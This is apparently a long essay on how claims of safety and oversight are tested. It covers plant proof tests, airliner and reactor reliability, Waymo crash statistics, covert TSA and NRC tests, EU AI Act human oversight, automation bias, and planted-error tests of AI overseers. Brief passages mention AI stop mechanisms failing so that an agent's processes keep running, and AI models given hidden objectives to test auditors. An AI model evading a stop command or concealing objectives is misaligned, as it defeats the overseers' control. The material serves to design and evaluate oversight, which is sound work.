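Chemical plants and refineries have automatic shutdown systems with more modest targets. When a sensor detects a problem such as excessive pressure, a controller closes a valve. In normal operation the valve may stay open for years. If it sticks, nobody knows until the pressure rises and the valve fails to close.

Plants therefore carry out proof tests to find these hidden failures. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants, has a clause on these tests. In the procedure described in Control Global's *How to develop SIF proof tests*, staff take the system out of service, test it, record the result, return it to service and compare the result with earlier ones.

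Suppose hidden faults arise in a system at a constant rate λ, and staff test the system at intervals of T and repair whatever they find. The probability that the system has failed by time t after a test is about λt, as long as λt is small. This probability rises steadily from zero just after a test to about λT just before the next one, so its average is about λT/2. This is the probability that the system will fail if an emergency occurs at a random moment.

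Take a failure rate of two in a million per hour and a yearly test, with 8,760 hours in a year:

0.000002 × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.0088.

The system would fail in about one emergency in 114. That is a failure probability of about 0.009, which is within the standards' range for safety integrity level 2 (0.001 to 0.01).

The calculation assumes that the test finds every fault. As Stewart (2017) points out in a trade magazine for the valve industry, many people take this for granted. But a test might, for example, confirm that a valve moves without checking that it closes tightly. If the yearly test misses a tenth of the faults, and nobody does a more thorough one for ten years, we have to add two terms:

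Faults the test finds: 0.9 × 0.000002 × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.0079.
Faults the test misses: 0.1 × 0.000002 × 87,600 / 2 ≈ 0.0088.

The total is about 0.017, which is outside the band and meets only level 1. The tenth of faults that the tests miss contributes more to this total than the other nine tenths, because those faults stay in place much longer. An inspector reading the records would still find a test for every year.

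Testing more often does little about faults that the test cannot find. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from the British regulator HSE, gives an example with illustrative figures in an appendix. A valve develops faults at a rate of 0.016 a year and is fully tested only every four years, when the plant shuts down, so its average probability of failure is 0.032. The operator then adds a partial test every three months, in which the valve moves only part of the way. This finds sticking valves and faulty solenoids, but not valves that fail to close completely or faults of unknown kinds. HSE calculates that the partial test lowers the average probability of failure to 0.015, so testing sixteen times as often only halves the risk. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from faults that the partial test misses.

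Proof tests also provide evidence about the claimed failure rate. If a company has 100 valves with λ equal to two in a million per hour, its yearly tests should find about 1.75 failed valves on average. There is only about a 3% chance of finding five or more, so the company could agree in advance that five or more failures in a year would refute the claimed rate. One year is enough because 100 valves accumulate 100 valve-years of operation. SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation, has written a guideline for the oil and gas industry on checking that shutdown systems keep their integrity level in operation, including what to consider before changing the interval between tests.

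An AI agent's stop mechanism can also fail unnoticed. For example, an engineer might change the agent's permissions so that the stop command no longer reaches one of its processes. The formula λT/2 does not describe such failures well, because one faulty change can disable every copy of the mechanism on the same day. Operators would therefore have to test the mechanism after each change as well as at regular intervals, and check that everything the agent had started has ended.

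### Why we know more about airliners than about reactors

Nobody can test an aircraft system for 340,000 years, so regulators officially establish that airliners are safe by combining tests of individual parts with calculations that treat the failures of backup parts as independent. Downer argues that this cannot justify the regulators' confidence, because the parts may fail for the same reason and nobody can be sure that a test resembles real use closely enough. For example, engineers check whether jet engines survive hitting birds by firing dead birds into them from a cannon. The birds are freshly killed because thawed ones have lost moisture, but experts still argue about the number, type and speed of the birds.

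Yet airliners have proved about as reliable as the regulators predicted. Downer argues that regulators really rely on the performance of earlier aircraft rather than the tests. They check that the changes are small and assume that the new aircraft will do about as well. This works because airlines fly large numbers of similar aircraft almost continuously and because manufacturers avoid novelty. Composite materials and electronic flight controls, for instance, spent decades in military aircraft before manufacturers put them into airliners. The industry also investigates its accidents thoroughly. After two de Havilland Comets broke up in flight in 1954, investigators found that cracks had started at the corners of the rectangular windows, which is why airliners now have oval ones.

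Reactors have no comparable record. About 400 were operating in 2011, and Downer calculates that even if all of them had run without an accident since the beginning of the nuclear age, they would have accumulated only a tenth of the operating experience needed to support the regulator's claims. Reactors also vary much more than airliners do, so we can infer less about one from experience with another.

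Downer tests this account on Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which broke with almost every convention of airliner design. If he is right, its safety record should have been worse than regulators expected. Concorde made about 50,000 flights and had one fatal crash, in 2000. An aircraft that crashes on average once in a million flights would have only about a 5% chance of crashing at least once in 50,000, so the record counts against any claim that Concorde was that safe. But one crash is weak evidence of how unsafe it was, because the data are compatible with anything from one crash in about 9,000 flights to one in about two million. Downer's statement that Concorde was ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners is a reasonable guess based on a single event.

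The record of ordinary airliners is also less conclusive than he suggests. He puts the number of Boeing 737 flights over Concorde's lifetime at about 232 million. If some system on the 737 had never failed on any of them, the 3/p rule would support a rate of at most one failure in 77 million flights, which still falls short of one in a billion hours. To support that lower rate, we have to pool data from several types of aircraft, which is legitimate only if they are similar enough, so the statistics rely on design stability as an auxiliary assumption.

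The Boeing 737 MAX tested that assumption after Downer's paper came out. It was a new version of an aircraft that had been flying since the 1960s, so by his account regulators should have been able to predict its reliability. Two crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, after new flight-control software reacted to faulty sensor readings by repeatedly pushing the nose down. A defender of Downer can reply that the software was the new part. Downer had also allowed, in a footnote, that even modest changes are sometimes fatal. Both points are fair, but his account would be easier to refute if he had stated beforehand how much change is too much.

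Littlewood and Strigini identified the difficulty in 1993. They argue that a series of small improvements can build trust if each version stays in use long enough to produce convincing statistics and engineers understand how the parts affect each other. Strengthening one part of a machine can shift the strain to another part that was not designed for it. In some large software systems, fixes eventually become as likely to make the system worse as better.

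Downer writes that the lack of data makes it impossible to check past safety calculations for reactors, but I think this is true only of favourable results. He cites estimates of roughly one serious meltdown in every 1,300 to 3,600 reactor-years. If engineers had claimed a rate of one in 100,000 and been right, there would have been only about a 3% chance of a meltdown in the first 3,000 reactor-years. The record of four hundred reactors is therefore more than enough to refute a claim of that kind, even though it is too small to support one.

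The nuclear industry can still reply, as its experts did after Chernobyl and Fukushima, that the reactors that failed were different from its own. Downer answers that if accidents at other kinds of reactor are irrelevant, so are the years those reactors ran safely, which leaves a new design with almost no record.

### What 271 million driverless miles can test

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this arithmetic to driverless cars. About 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. By the 3/p rule, driverless cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to support the claim that they were no worse than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

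This made road testing look hopeless at the time, but the robotaxi company Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had about 182 crashes with a reported injury (0.67 per million miles), where human drivers would have had about 1,023 (3.77 per million miles) over the same distance on comparable streets, a reduction of 82%. Crashes with a serious injury or a death fell by 95%, from about 58 to three.

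Waymo's cars have driven enough miles to test claims about injury crashes well, because injury crashes are far more common than deaths. If the cars had been as dangerous as the average driver, they would have had hundreds more injury crashes, too many to explain by chance.

The choice of comparison is more open to doubt than the statistics. Many crashes by human drivers are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human crash rate by assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the human rate falls to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's cars still have about 74% fewer.

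Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made a separate check for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund. Companies have to report even trivial crashes involving driverless cars to the federal government. The researchers read the descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They found that over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. In Austin the cars did 3% worse than humans, but this was based on two crashes. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and reports 84% fewer injury crashes.

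Teoh and colleagues note that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. This explains some of the difference in injuries. But Waymo's cars also had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle, and Waymo says its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside.

So the mileage now strongly supports the claim that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than the average human driver on surface streets in the cities where they operate. It says little about several neighbouring claims:

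- **Freeways and snow.** Waymo leaves freeways out of the comparison because it has driven too few miles on them, and its current cities get no appreciable snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have also pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.
- **Rarer kinds of crash.** Waymo had nine head-on crashes in which an airbag went off, where human drivers would have had about 13. This difference could be chance.
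- **Good drivers.** The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A car that beats this average might still be worse than a sober and attentive driver.

Deaths are a borderline case. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to compare fatal crashes, and it does not report them separately. In the data that Teoh and colleagues used, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, a rate that would give about six over the distance Waymo has driven. If Waymo's cars were equally dangerous, there would be about a 2% chance of their being involved in one or none, so a record that good would already be statistically significant. But the human average includes many fast roads on which Waymo seldom drives. On slower streets we would expect fewer than six fatal crashes, and the test would be weaker.

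A low crash rate also does not show that the cars are governable, since they may rarely crash simply because the driving software is good. If Waymo claimed that its staff could stop a malfunctioning car within ten seconds, even a billion miles without a crash would not test that claim. Someone would have to make cars malfunction on purpose and time how long staff took to stop them.

### When the software changes every few weeks

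Waymo combines crashes from all its software versions, because dividing the miles among them would leave too few for each. It points out that car safety researchers often do this, and that most of its miles are recent. This is reasonable for judging whether the service as a whole has reduced injuries, but the cars on the road today may run software that has driven very few miles.

Waymo was already driving more than four million miles a week when it published figures for its first 170 million miles. If it changed the software every four weeks, each version would cover at least 16 million miles. The table shows how many miles a single version would have to drive without a crash of each kind to support the claim that it is no worse than the average human driver. The figures are calculated with the 3/p rule, using Waymo's human crash rates for the first two rows and those of Teoh and colleagues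 for the third.

| Kind of crash | Human rate per million miles | Clean miles needed | Time at four million miles a week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | Under two days |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | About three and a half weeks |
| Death | 0.022 | 136 million | About eight months |

A version that is replaced after a month can therefore drive just enough miles to establish its own safety record on serious injuries, provided there are none. Even Waymo's cars would not always cover 0.8 million miles without an ordinary injury, but a few weeks of data are plenty to compare the rates of those injuries. For deaths, each version would need to stay on the road for eight months, by which time Waymo would have released eight newer versions.

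A bad update is easier to detect. Over 16 million miles, Waymo's usual rate would produce about 11 injury crashes. If Waymo treated 17 or more as a warning, a version as safe as the earlier ones would trigger it about 5% of the time, and a version with twice the injury-crash rate would trigger it about 86% of the time. But the worse version would cause about 11 additional injury crashes over those miles, so Waymo has good reason to test new software before releasing it.

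Waymo tests each version before release, using what it calls its Safety Framework, and treats the road data as a check on that process. Each release is one trial of the claim that the process approves only safe versions. To support the claim that fewer than one release in ten is worse than the average driver, Waymo would need about 30 good releases in a row, which would take more than two years at one every four weeks. One or two bad releases would cast serious doubt on a stronger claim, such as fewer than one in 1,000. If Waymo changes the process during those two years, it has to argue that the old releases still count, as Boeing had to argue that the 737 MAX was still a 737.

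Teoh and colleagues could compare only Waymo with human drivers, because the other companies operating highly automated cars publish little or no mileage data. The federal government requires those companies to report their crashes but not their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

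## Testing inspectors and human overseers with planted failures

Making cars malfunction on purpose would test Waymo's staff, and the same method works for other overseers. If an inspector reports no violations for a month, there may have been none, or the inspector may have missed them all. To find out, a tester can plant a fault or violation without warning the overseers and see whether they catch it.

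A test with planted failures can show whether oversight works, which ordinary records cannot, because the tester knows how many failures there were. The result still depends on auxiliary assumptions, mainly that the planted failures resemble real ones and that the overseers cannot tell they are being tested. US agencies have tested airport screeners, licensing officials and nuclear guards in this way, and have often argued about whether those assumptions held.

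### Undercover tests at airports

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) is responsible for screening passengers and baggage at about 440 US airports. In a covert test, someone poses as a passenger and tries to get a mock bomb or weapon through screening on the body, in a carry-on bag or in checked baggage. The testers notify the airport's senior TSA official and the local police, but not the screeners. According to GAO's *TSA Covert Testing*, a screener who fails must by law complete remedial training before doing that task again.

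In the best-known tests, in 2015, auditors working for the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, got banned items past TSA screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. ABC News reported the figure and officials confirmed it to CNN, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *TSA administrator reassigned after screeners fail security tests*. The official results are classified, but the inspector general told Congress in *TSA* (Roth, 2015) that his auditors had tested eight airports of different sizes, with consistent results at all of them. He said that equipment, procedures and people had all failed, and that some layers of security were missing altogether.

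Seventy tests are enough to judge the national agency as a whole. Three catches in 70 are compatible with a true detection rate of about 1% to 12%. If screeners caught one item in five, which would still be very poor, the chance of their catching three or fewer in 70 tests would be about one in 6,000. The sample is too small to compare airports, since each had only about nine tests.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Changes at TSA following Homeland Security airport probe* reports that the department's secretary, Jeh Johnson, reassigned TSA's acting head and ordered new training for officers and new tests of the equipment. He also said that such numbers "never look good out of context", according to Gephardt Daily's *TSA Chief Reassigned After Airport Screeners Fail 95 Percent of Security Tests*. The context could include intelligence work and other defences that stop attackers before they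 reach the airport. Those defences might support a claim about aviation security as a whole, but not a claim that checkpoints reliably find weapons.

In later tests, the DHS Office of Inspector General (2017) found weaknesses in the screeners' performance, the equipment and the procedures. A source told ABC that the failure rate was around 80%, according to International Airport Review. Outsiders cannot tell whether this is an improvement on the earlier 96%, because they do not know how many tests there were or whether the items were equally hard to find.

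Tests of checked baggage screening show why oversight should not be judged by its cost. Between 2009 and 2014, TSA spent $540 million on equipment for screening checked bags and $11 million on training, according to *Testimony of Deputy Assistant* (2019), a statement to Congress from the inspector general's office. When auditors repeated their tests in 2014, they found no improvement since 2009. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Vulnerabilities Continue to Exist in TSA's Checked Baggage Screening* (2022) reported weaknesses again.

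An oversight regime also has to fix the weaknesses its tests reveal. At a 2019 U.S. House hearing, the chairman quoted GAO's finding that TSA had identified nine vulnerabilities through covert tests since 2015 and had formally resolved none by September 2018. TSA's process for fixing vulnerabilities had no deadlines for its main steps. GAO later reported that the Department of Homeland Security had added some deadlines.

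In 2025, another round of undercover tests raised the question of whether TSA's machines could find threats hidden in shoes, which passengers no longer had to take off. According to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, the Department of Homeland Security restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them the TSA leaders who could have fixed the problem. Kristi Noem, then the secretary, told lawmakers that the department had implemented all the recommendations. In March 2026 the inspector general wrote that he had seen no evidence of this, and nearly five months after his report TSA had not formally responded.

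### Blaming the test

An agency that fails a covert test can blame the test, just as scientists can blame an auxiliary assumption when a prediction fails. TSA's own testers used to leave equipment failures out of their records. Nextgov's *TSA needs to improve undercover aviation security tests, GAO says* (2008) quotes their explanation that a machine that missed a badly made mock bomb might have been working properly. This worry was reasonable, and the testers could have checked it by putting the same item through a machine known to work. But unless someone records the failure, nobody will know to check. TSA agreed in 2008 to start recording such failures. Six years later, the inspector general's auditors found that it still had no process for identifying why equipment had failed.

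Agencies can also say the testers were better than any real attacker. Roth anticipated this reply to the 2015 tests and said his testers were auditors without special knowledge or training. The Washington Times (2015) reported that this undercut the department's explanation of the result.

Testers can also make the opposite mistake and leave out the attacks that matter most. TSA's risk assessment for 2016 listed 20 ways of attacking through the faster lanes for low-risk travellers. GAO found that only one of the 30 scenarios in the following year's programme for testing screeners used those lanes. Even if the screeners had passed every test, we would have learned little about security in those lanes.

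### When the overseers know

Screeners who expect a test are likely to pay more attention than usual. San Francisco's airport used a private screening company, Covenant Aviation Security, under TSA's supervision. Between August 2003 and May 2004, the company's control-room employees followed undercover testers on surveillance cameras and told checkpoint screeners what the testers looked like and when they were coming. Local TSA managers said they had wanted the testers tracked on camera so that any breach could be contained, and had never told anyone to broadcast descriptions. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of Allegations Regarding San Francisco International Airport* (2006) records evidence from the company that one of those managers had given the instruction to broadcast them. The practice ended after a control-room employee refused to take part.

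A second leak happened by email in April 2006, when the inspector general's auditors had visited three of 14 airports. TSA's communications office sent 388 staff a message describing two testers and their trick of changing the date on a boarding pass. The recipients included four officials at airports the auditors had not yet visited. A senior official recalled the message within 14 minutes, but at least 187 people had read it, and nobody told the auditors.

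TSA denied that the email had compromised the tests. It argued that airport police had spread the warning first, and that the duty officer who forwarded it had thought the testers might be impostors. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (2009) replied that nobody at TSA had alerted the FBI or even TSA's own intelligence staff, as staff surely would have if they had believed impostors were trying to put bombs on aircraft.

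Tests can also leak in less dramatic ways. To check the tests that local TSA staff ran at their own airports, headquarters sent teams to run the same scenarios. GAO compared the two sets of results, using 12,000 tests from 2017 and about 3,600 from the first half of 2018. In every six-month period, the local teams reported higher detection rates at checkpoints, and the gap was larger than TSA's own rules allowed. A screener at one airport explained that the testers always used the same bag. At another, the official in charge of the tests stood at the checkpoint during them. Some of the difference may instead have arisen because about 80 local teams built their own test items, some of which were probably easier to spot. TSA reported the higher local figures to the White House budget office.

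A leaked warning can help people pass a test, so it weakens the evidence from a good result but doesn't excuse a bad one. If some screeners in 2015 did know they were being tested, their detection rate without a warning was probably even lower than three in 70.

### Sham companies and radioactive material

GAO has also tested the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which, together with most of the states, licenses the use of radioactive material in medicine and industry. Officials rank the material in five categories by how dangerous it is. A category 3 quantity is enough to injure a person permanently, and a category 2 quantity is at least ten times the amount needed for that. Terrorists could use such material in a dirty bomb, which scatters it with ordinary explosives.

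In 2007, GAO's investigators applied for licences in the names of fictitious companies. The NRC granted one. According to ASIS International, the investigators did not have to leave their Washington office to get it, except to handle the post. They then altered the licence to remove the limit on how much they could buy. They also applied to a state regulator, but withdrew when its officials said they would visit the company's premises. GAO reports that the NRC suspended its licensing programme as a result of the investigation.

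The NRC and the states then made such visits a standard check on unknown applicants. GAO tested the new system with three more sham companies, each with an empty rented office that the investigators made no attempt to disguise. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) reports that the officials who visited two of the offices refused a licence. The third official accepted the investigators' assurances and granted one. Using that licence and an altered copy of it, the investigators got two suppliers to agree to sell them category 3 quantities of radioactive material that together made a category 2 quantity.

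We cannot tell from three applications whether officials would license one sham company in ten or three in four. But a single licence issued to a sham company refutes a claim that only legitimate companies can get a licence. The test also showed where the problem was, since the visit had worked when officials asked hard questions.

NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation* pointed out that the investigators had never obtained any material, so the public had not been at risk. To address this objection, investigators in the next test used forged licences to order material from two US suppliers, who shipped it. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) includes photographs of the packages, which the investigators refused on delivery. A third order failed because a foreign supplier checked the licence with a state regulator, which US rules did not require, and the regulator called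 the FBI. NRC again replied that the public had been safe, this time because GAO had controlled the operation. That is true, but a terrorist with the same forged licence would have accepted the package.

NRC officials said they could order suppliers to verify licences immediately but saw too little reason to. They counted only prompt deaths and immediate health effects from radiation, which are unlikely with a category 3 quantity. GAO also counted evacuations and clean-up costs, and cited an accident at the University of Washington that involved less than a category 3 quantity and cost $156 million. Both agencies accepted that the purchases had succeeded, but they disagreed about which harm the licences were supposed to prevent. Anyone making a claim of governability should therefore name the harm beforehand.

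The NRC chose to write a new rule instead and did not expect to finish it before the end of 2023. In March 2024 its commissioners split two to two on the proposal, so the NRC did not adopt it. GAO's June letter, *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), says that the NRC has still not added security features to ensure that buyers use only valid licences.

### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The NRC also tests the guards at nuclear power stations by staging attacks. A team with mock weapons tries to reach the equipment whose destruction could damage the reactor's core. In the 1990s, these exercises exposed serious weaknesses in nearly half the plants tested. Since 2005, federal law has required an exercise at each plant at least once every three years.

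The guards know when the attack will take place, because a second group with real weapons has to protect the plant during the exercise. So the exercise shows how well guards fight when they are ready, but reveals little about how alert they are on an ordinary night. In *Oversight of Security at Commercial Nuclear Power Plants Needs to Be Strengthened* (2003), GAO also found that plants in the early exercises had used more guards than on a normal day, that the attackers had no training in terrorist tactics, and that some of the weapons were rubber guns. These flaws all favoured the guards, so their frequent defeats are stronger evidence of weak security. The NRC later introduced laser equipment and a trained attack force.

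In June 2003, guards at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, defeated all four mock attacks in a test, although a computer simulation had predicted that they would lose two. The discrepancy made the site manager suspicious. The Department of Energy's inspector general found that two members of the guard force had seen the simulations before the test, and concluded in *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) that the results were unreliable. Without the prediction, the four wins might have been taken as evidence of excellent security.

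### What the EU asks of people who oversee AI

AI systems now recommend whom to hire, who gets credit and which patients need urgent care, and lawmakers often rely on people to catch their mistakes. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The overseers must be able to:

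- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse it;
- stop the system safely.

When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, two competent people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can exempt police and border authorities from this rule.

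Article 14 does not specify what share of errors overseers should catch. Most of its duties concern what overseers are able to do. A company could therefore provide a manual, a warning about automation bias and a stop button, and argue that it has complied even if its overseers approve everything. A regulator could reply that such oversight is not effective, but the article includes no measure of effectiveness.

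Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks that rules of this kind rest on an untested assumption. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. The promise of human oversight can also make a faulty algorithm look acceptable and shift the blame for its mistakes onto the people who are supposed to supervise it. Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to produce evidence that its proposed oversight works and to submit that evidence to public review.

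People catch some kinds of AI error quite well, so Green's pessimism may not apply to every task. This barely weakens his proposal, because an agency whose overseers are good at their job should be able to show it.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of producing such evidence. An auditor could use a checklist, with items such as "there is a stop button" or "the overseer has received adequate training". A checklist is cheap, but it shows only that the procedures exist. Alternatively, researchers could run an experiment that counts how many bad outputs overseers notice and correctly override while monitoring the system for a set time. Experiments measure what the law is supposed to achieve, but they need specialists, and their results may not carry over from hospitals to banks. It is also unclear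 how often to repeat them, for example whether to do so after every software update or change of staff.

As a compromise, Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and running an experiment if the results are unclear. This approach would miss the most worrying case, a company with perfect paperwork and useless overseers, because its checklist results would look clear. It would be safer to choose companies for experiments at random, or according to how much harm their systems could do.

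Some errors are also hard to plant because people disagree about what counts as one. If a tester changes an applicant's income from €40,000 to €4,000, everyone can agree that the overseer should notice. Whether a rejection is unfair is harder to settle, because fairness has several definitions and no decision can satisfy them all. The tester then has to choose a definition beforehand, and the result applies only to unfairness under that definition.

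### How often people catch AI errors

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figure fell from 80% to 20%.

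Warning people about automation bias does not seem to be enough to prevent it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial of 44 doctors who had all completed a course on using AI. Half of them received sound advice from a chatbot on six cases, and the other half received advice with errors planted in three of the six. The first group scored about 85% for diagnostic reasoning and the second about 73%. The trial cannot show whether the course helped, because every doctor had taken it, but it does show that they were still vulnerable to bad advice afterward.

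Adding a person can also make the results worse than the AI would get alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat the person alone when the person was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks, so the second case is probably more common now.

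### Catching most errors and still doing harm

Oversight can introduce more errors than it removes. Suppose an AI system decides 10,000 cases and gets 200 wrong. An overseer corrects 120 of those errors (60%) but also wrongly overturns 3% of the 9,800 correct decisions, which creates 294 new errors. With the 80 errors the overseer missed, the total rises from 200 to 374.

In general, let e be the AI's error rate, c the share of its errors that the overseer catches, and f the share of its correct decisions that the overseer wrongly overturns. Oversight reduces the number of errors only if

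c × e > f × (1 − e).

With e = 0.02 and c = 0.6, f has to be below about 1.2%. At f = 3%, even an overseer who caught all the AI's errors would leave 294 errors, more than the AI made alone.

The same overseer would be useful with a worse AI system, as the table shows.

| AI's errors in 10,000 cases | Caught | Missed | New errors | Errors after oversight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 60 | 40 | 297 | 337 |
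| 200 | 120 | 80 | 294 | 374 |
| 500 | 300 | 200 | 285 | 485 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 270 | 670 |

This overseer stops being helpful when the AI's error rate falls below about 4.8%. A company could therefore make useful oversight harmful just by improving its AI.

The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, which they often are not. In the original example, the overseer prevents 120 errors and causes 294, so oversight is still worthwhile if the errors it prevents are on average more than about two and a half times as harmful as those it causes. This could easily be true if the AI overlooks tumours and the overseer orders unnecessary follow-up scans. It is less likely if both kinds of error are wrongly refused loans.

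Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding goals for oversight: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and having human and AI do better together than either could alone. The overseer in the example does fairly well at detection but fails at the third goal. An auditor who saw only the 414 overrides might be impressed by how often the overseer intervened, although 71% of the overrides were mistakes.

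### Planting errors for AI overseers

A good test of AI overseers therefore has to include correct decisions as well as planted errors. Otherwise, an overseer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. The auditor's test in the earlier example has this flaw, because all 50 outputs given to the reviewer were harmful.

The planted errors also have to be rare, because people search less carefully for things they seldom find. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers looked for tools in simulated X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the bags contained one, and 30% when only one bag in a hundred did. A test in which half the decisions are wrong could make an overseer seem much better at catching errors than they are at work.

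But testing takes longer when planted errors are rare. To estimate a catch rate of about 60% to within ten percentage points, a tester needs roughly 90 planted errors. If one case in every 100 contains a planted error, the test requires 9,000 cases, which might take a busy credit department weeks and a small hospital years. Several hospitals with the same system could pool their results, as long as their overseers work under similar conditions.

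Airport security has found a way to run such tests continuously. TSA projects fictional guns and explosives onto the X-ray images of real bags, as FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* describes. A bank could likewise slip false recommendations into a loan officer's queue. It would have to withdraw each one before it affected a customer, much as GAO's investigators refused delivery of the radioactive material. It should also make the false recommendations look like the AI's real mistakes, or the officers may learn to spot the tests and nothing else. (Researchers also plant hidden objectives in AI models to test the people who audit them.)

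### Proof drills

In *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* (The Regulatory Review, March 2026), Kostakis Bouzoukas, who works on the governance of large software systems, proposes a more modest test: regular "proof drills". An examiner picks one recent case in which an AI system influenced the outcome, and the organisation has to reconstruct the case from its records within a set time, such as 72 hours.

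Suppose a company uses AI to sort complaints, and the examiner asks why a safety complaint got low priority. The company has to produce a file showing what the system received and recommended, which version was running, where the important information came from, and who reviewed or changed the result. If it cannot, Bouzoukas would treat the gap as a weakness to fix and retest, without assuming that anyone did wrong.

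These drills can refute a claim that a company's decisions are traceable. If the examiner picks the cases at random, a company that can reconstruct only half of its cases has a 50% chance of passing one drill but about a 3% chance of passing five. If the company picks the cases, it can pass every time.

Proof drills do not test whether overseers catch errors. In the example above, the company could produce complete files, each with a name and a timestamp, for all 80 errors that the overseer missed and all 294 that the overseer introduced. Bouzoukas does not claim that the drills test this, since his aim is to let examiners rely on records instead of assurances. An examiner who wanted to test both the records and the overseer could plant an error, wait for the overseer to deal with the case, and then ask for the file. The decision would show whether the overseer had caught the error, and the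 file would show what information the overseer had at the time.

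## Financial regulation: claims checked against later losses

Testers plant failures because real ones are often rare or hard to see, but a bank's trading losses are common and easy to see. The bank calculates its profit or loss at the end of every trading day, so supervisors can compare its predictions with the results about 250 times a year. They have done this since the late 1990s, under rules that specify how many wrong predictions are too many.

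Other financial claims are harder to check, such as the claim that a mortgage company would survive a housing crash or that a company's accounting controls work. Later events have tested some of these too, and often shown them to be false.

### Value at risk

A bank's value at risk is a loss from trading shares, bonds and currencies that it expects to exceed only rarely. If a bank puts its one-day value at risk at €10 million with 99% confidence, it is claiming a 1% chance of losing more than €10 million the next day. It can calculate this figure by working out how its current holdings would have performed on each of the last 500 trading days and picking the loss that only five of those days exceeded.

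The claim does not specify how bad the worst days will be. A loss of €11 million and a loss of €500 million each count as one exceptional day.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, lets banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they need against trading losses. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before anyone else's does. Banks prefer to hold less capital, which gives them a reason to choose models that understate the risk. To keep using its model, a bank must therefore pass a backtest, which compares the model's past predictions with what happened.

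The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* defines an exception as a day on which a bank's loss exceeded the value at risk predicted for that day. The bank counts the exceptions over the last 12 months twice, once using its actual result and once using a hypothetical result, which is what it would have gained or lost if it had kept the previous evening's holdings unchanged. The hypothetical result is the fairer test of the model, because the model's predictions don't cover trades made during the day, but the actual result can reveal risks that come from those trades. The higher of the two counts applies.

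Some of the rules make it harder for a bank to excuse its model's failures. Any day for which the bank cannot calculate its result or its value at risk counts as an exception. The day's result excludes fees and commissions, because steady fee income could hide a bad model. The bank must explain every exception in writing, but the exception normally still counts. The main way to have one disregarded is to show that the loss came from a risk the model could not cover, and that the bank already held enough separate capital for that risk to absorb the day's entire loss. Even then, the supervisor can object.

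### Why there is no single pass mark

An accurate model should produce two or three exceptions in 250 days, but will sometimes produce more by chance. Supervisors have to decide how many are too many, and the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the chances of error for each possible cutoff. The table shows three of these cutoffs. A model with 97% coverage predicts too small a loss on 3% of days, three times as often as the bank claims.

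| Reject the model at | Accurate models rejected | Models with 98% coverage accepted | Models with 97% coverage accepted | Models with 95% coverage accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 or more exceptions | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| 7 or more exceptions | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% | 3.1% |
| 10 or more exceptions | Under 0.1% | 97.0% | 77.9% | 19.5% |

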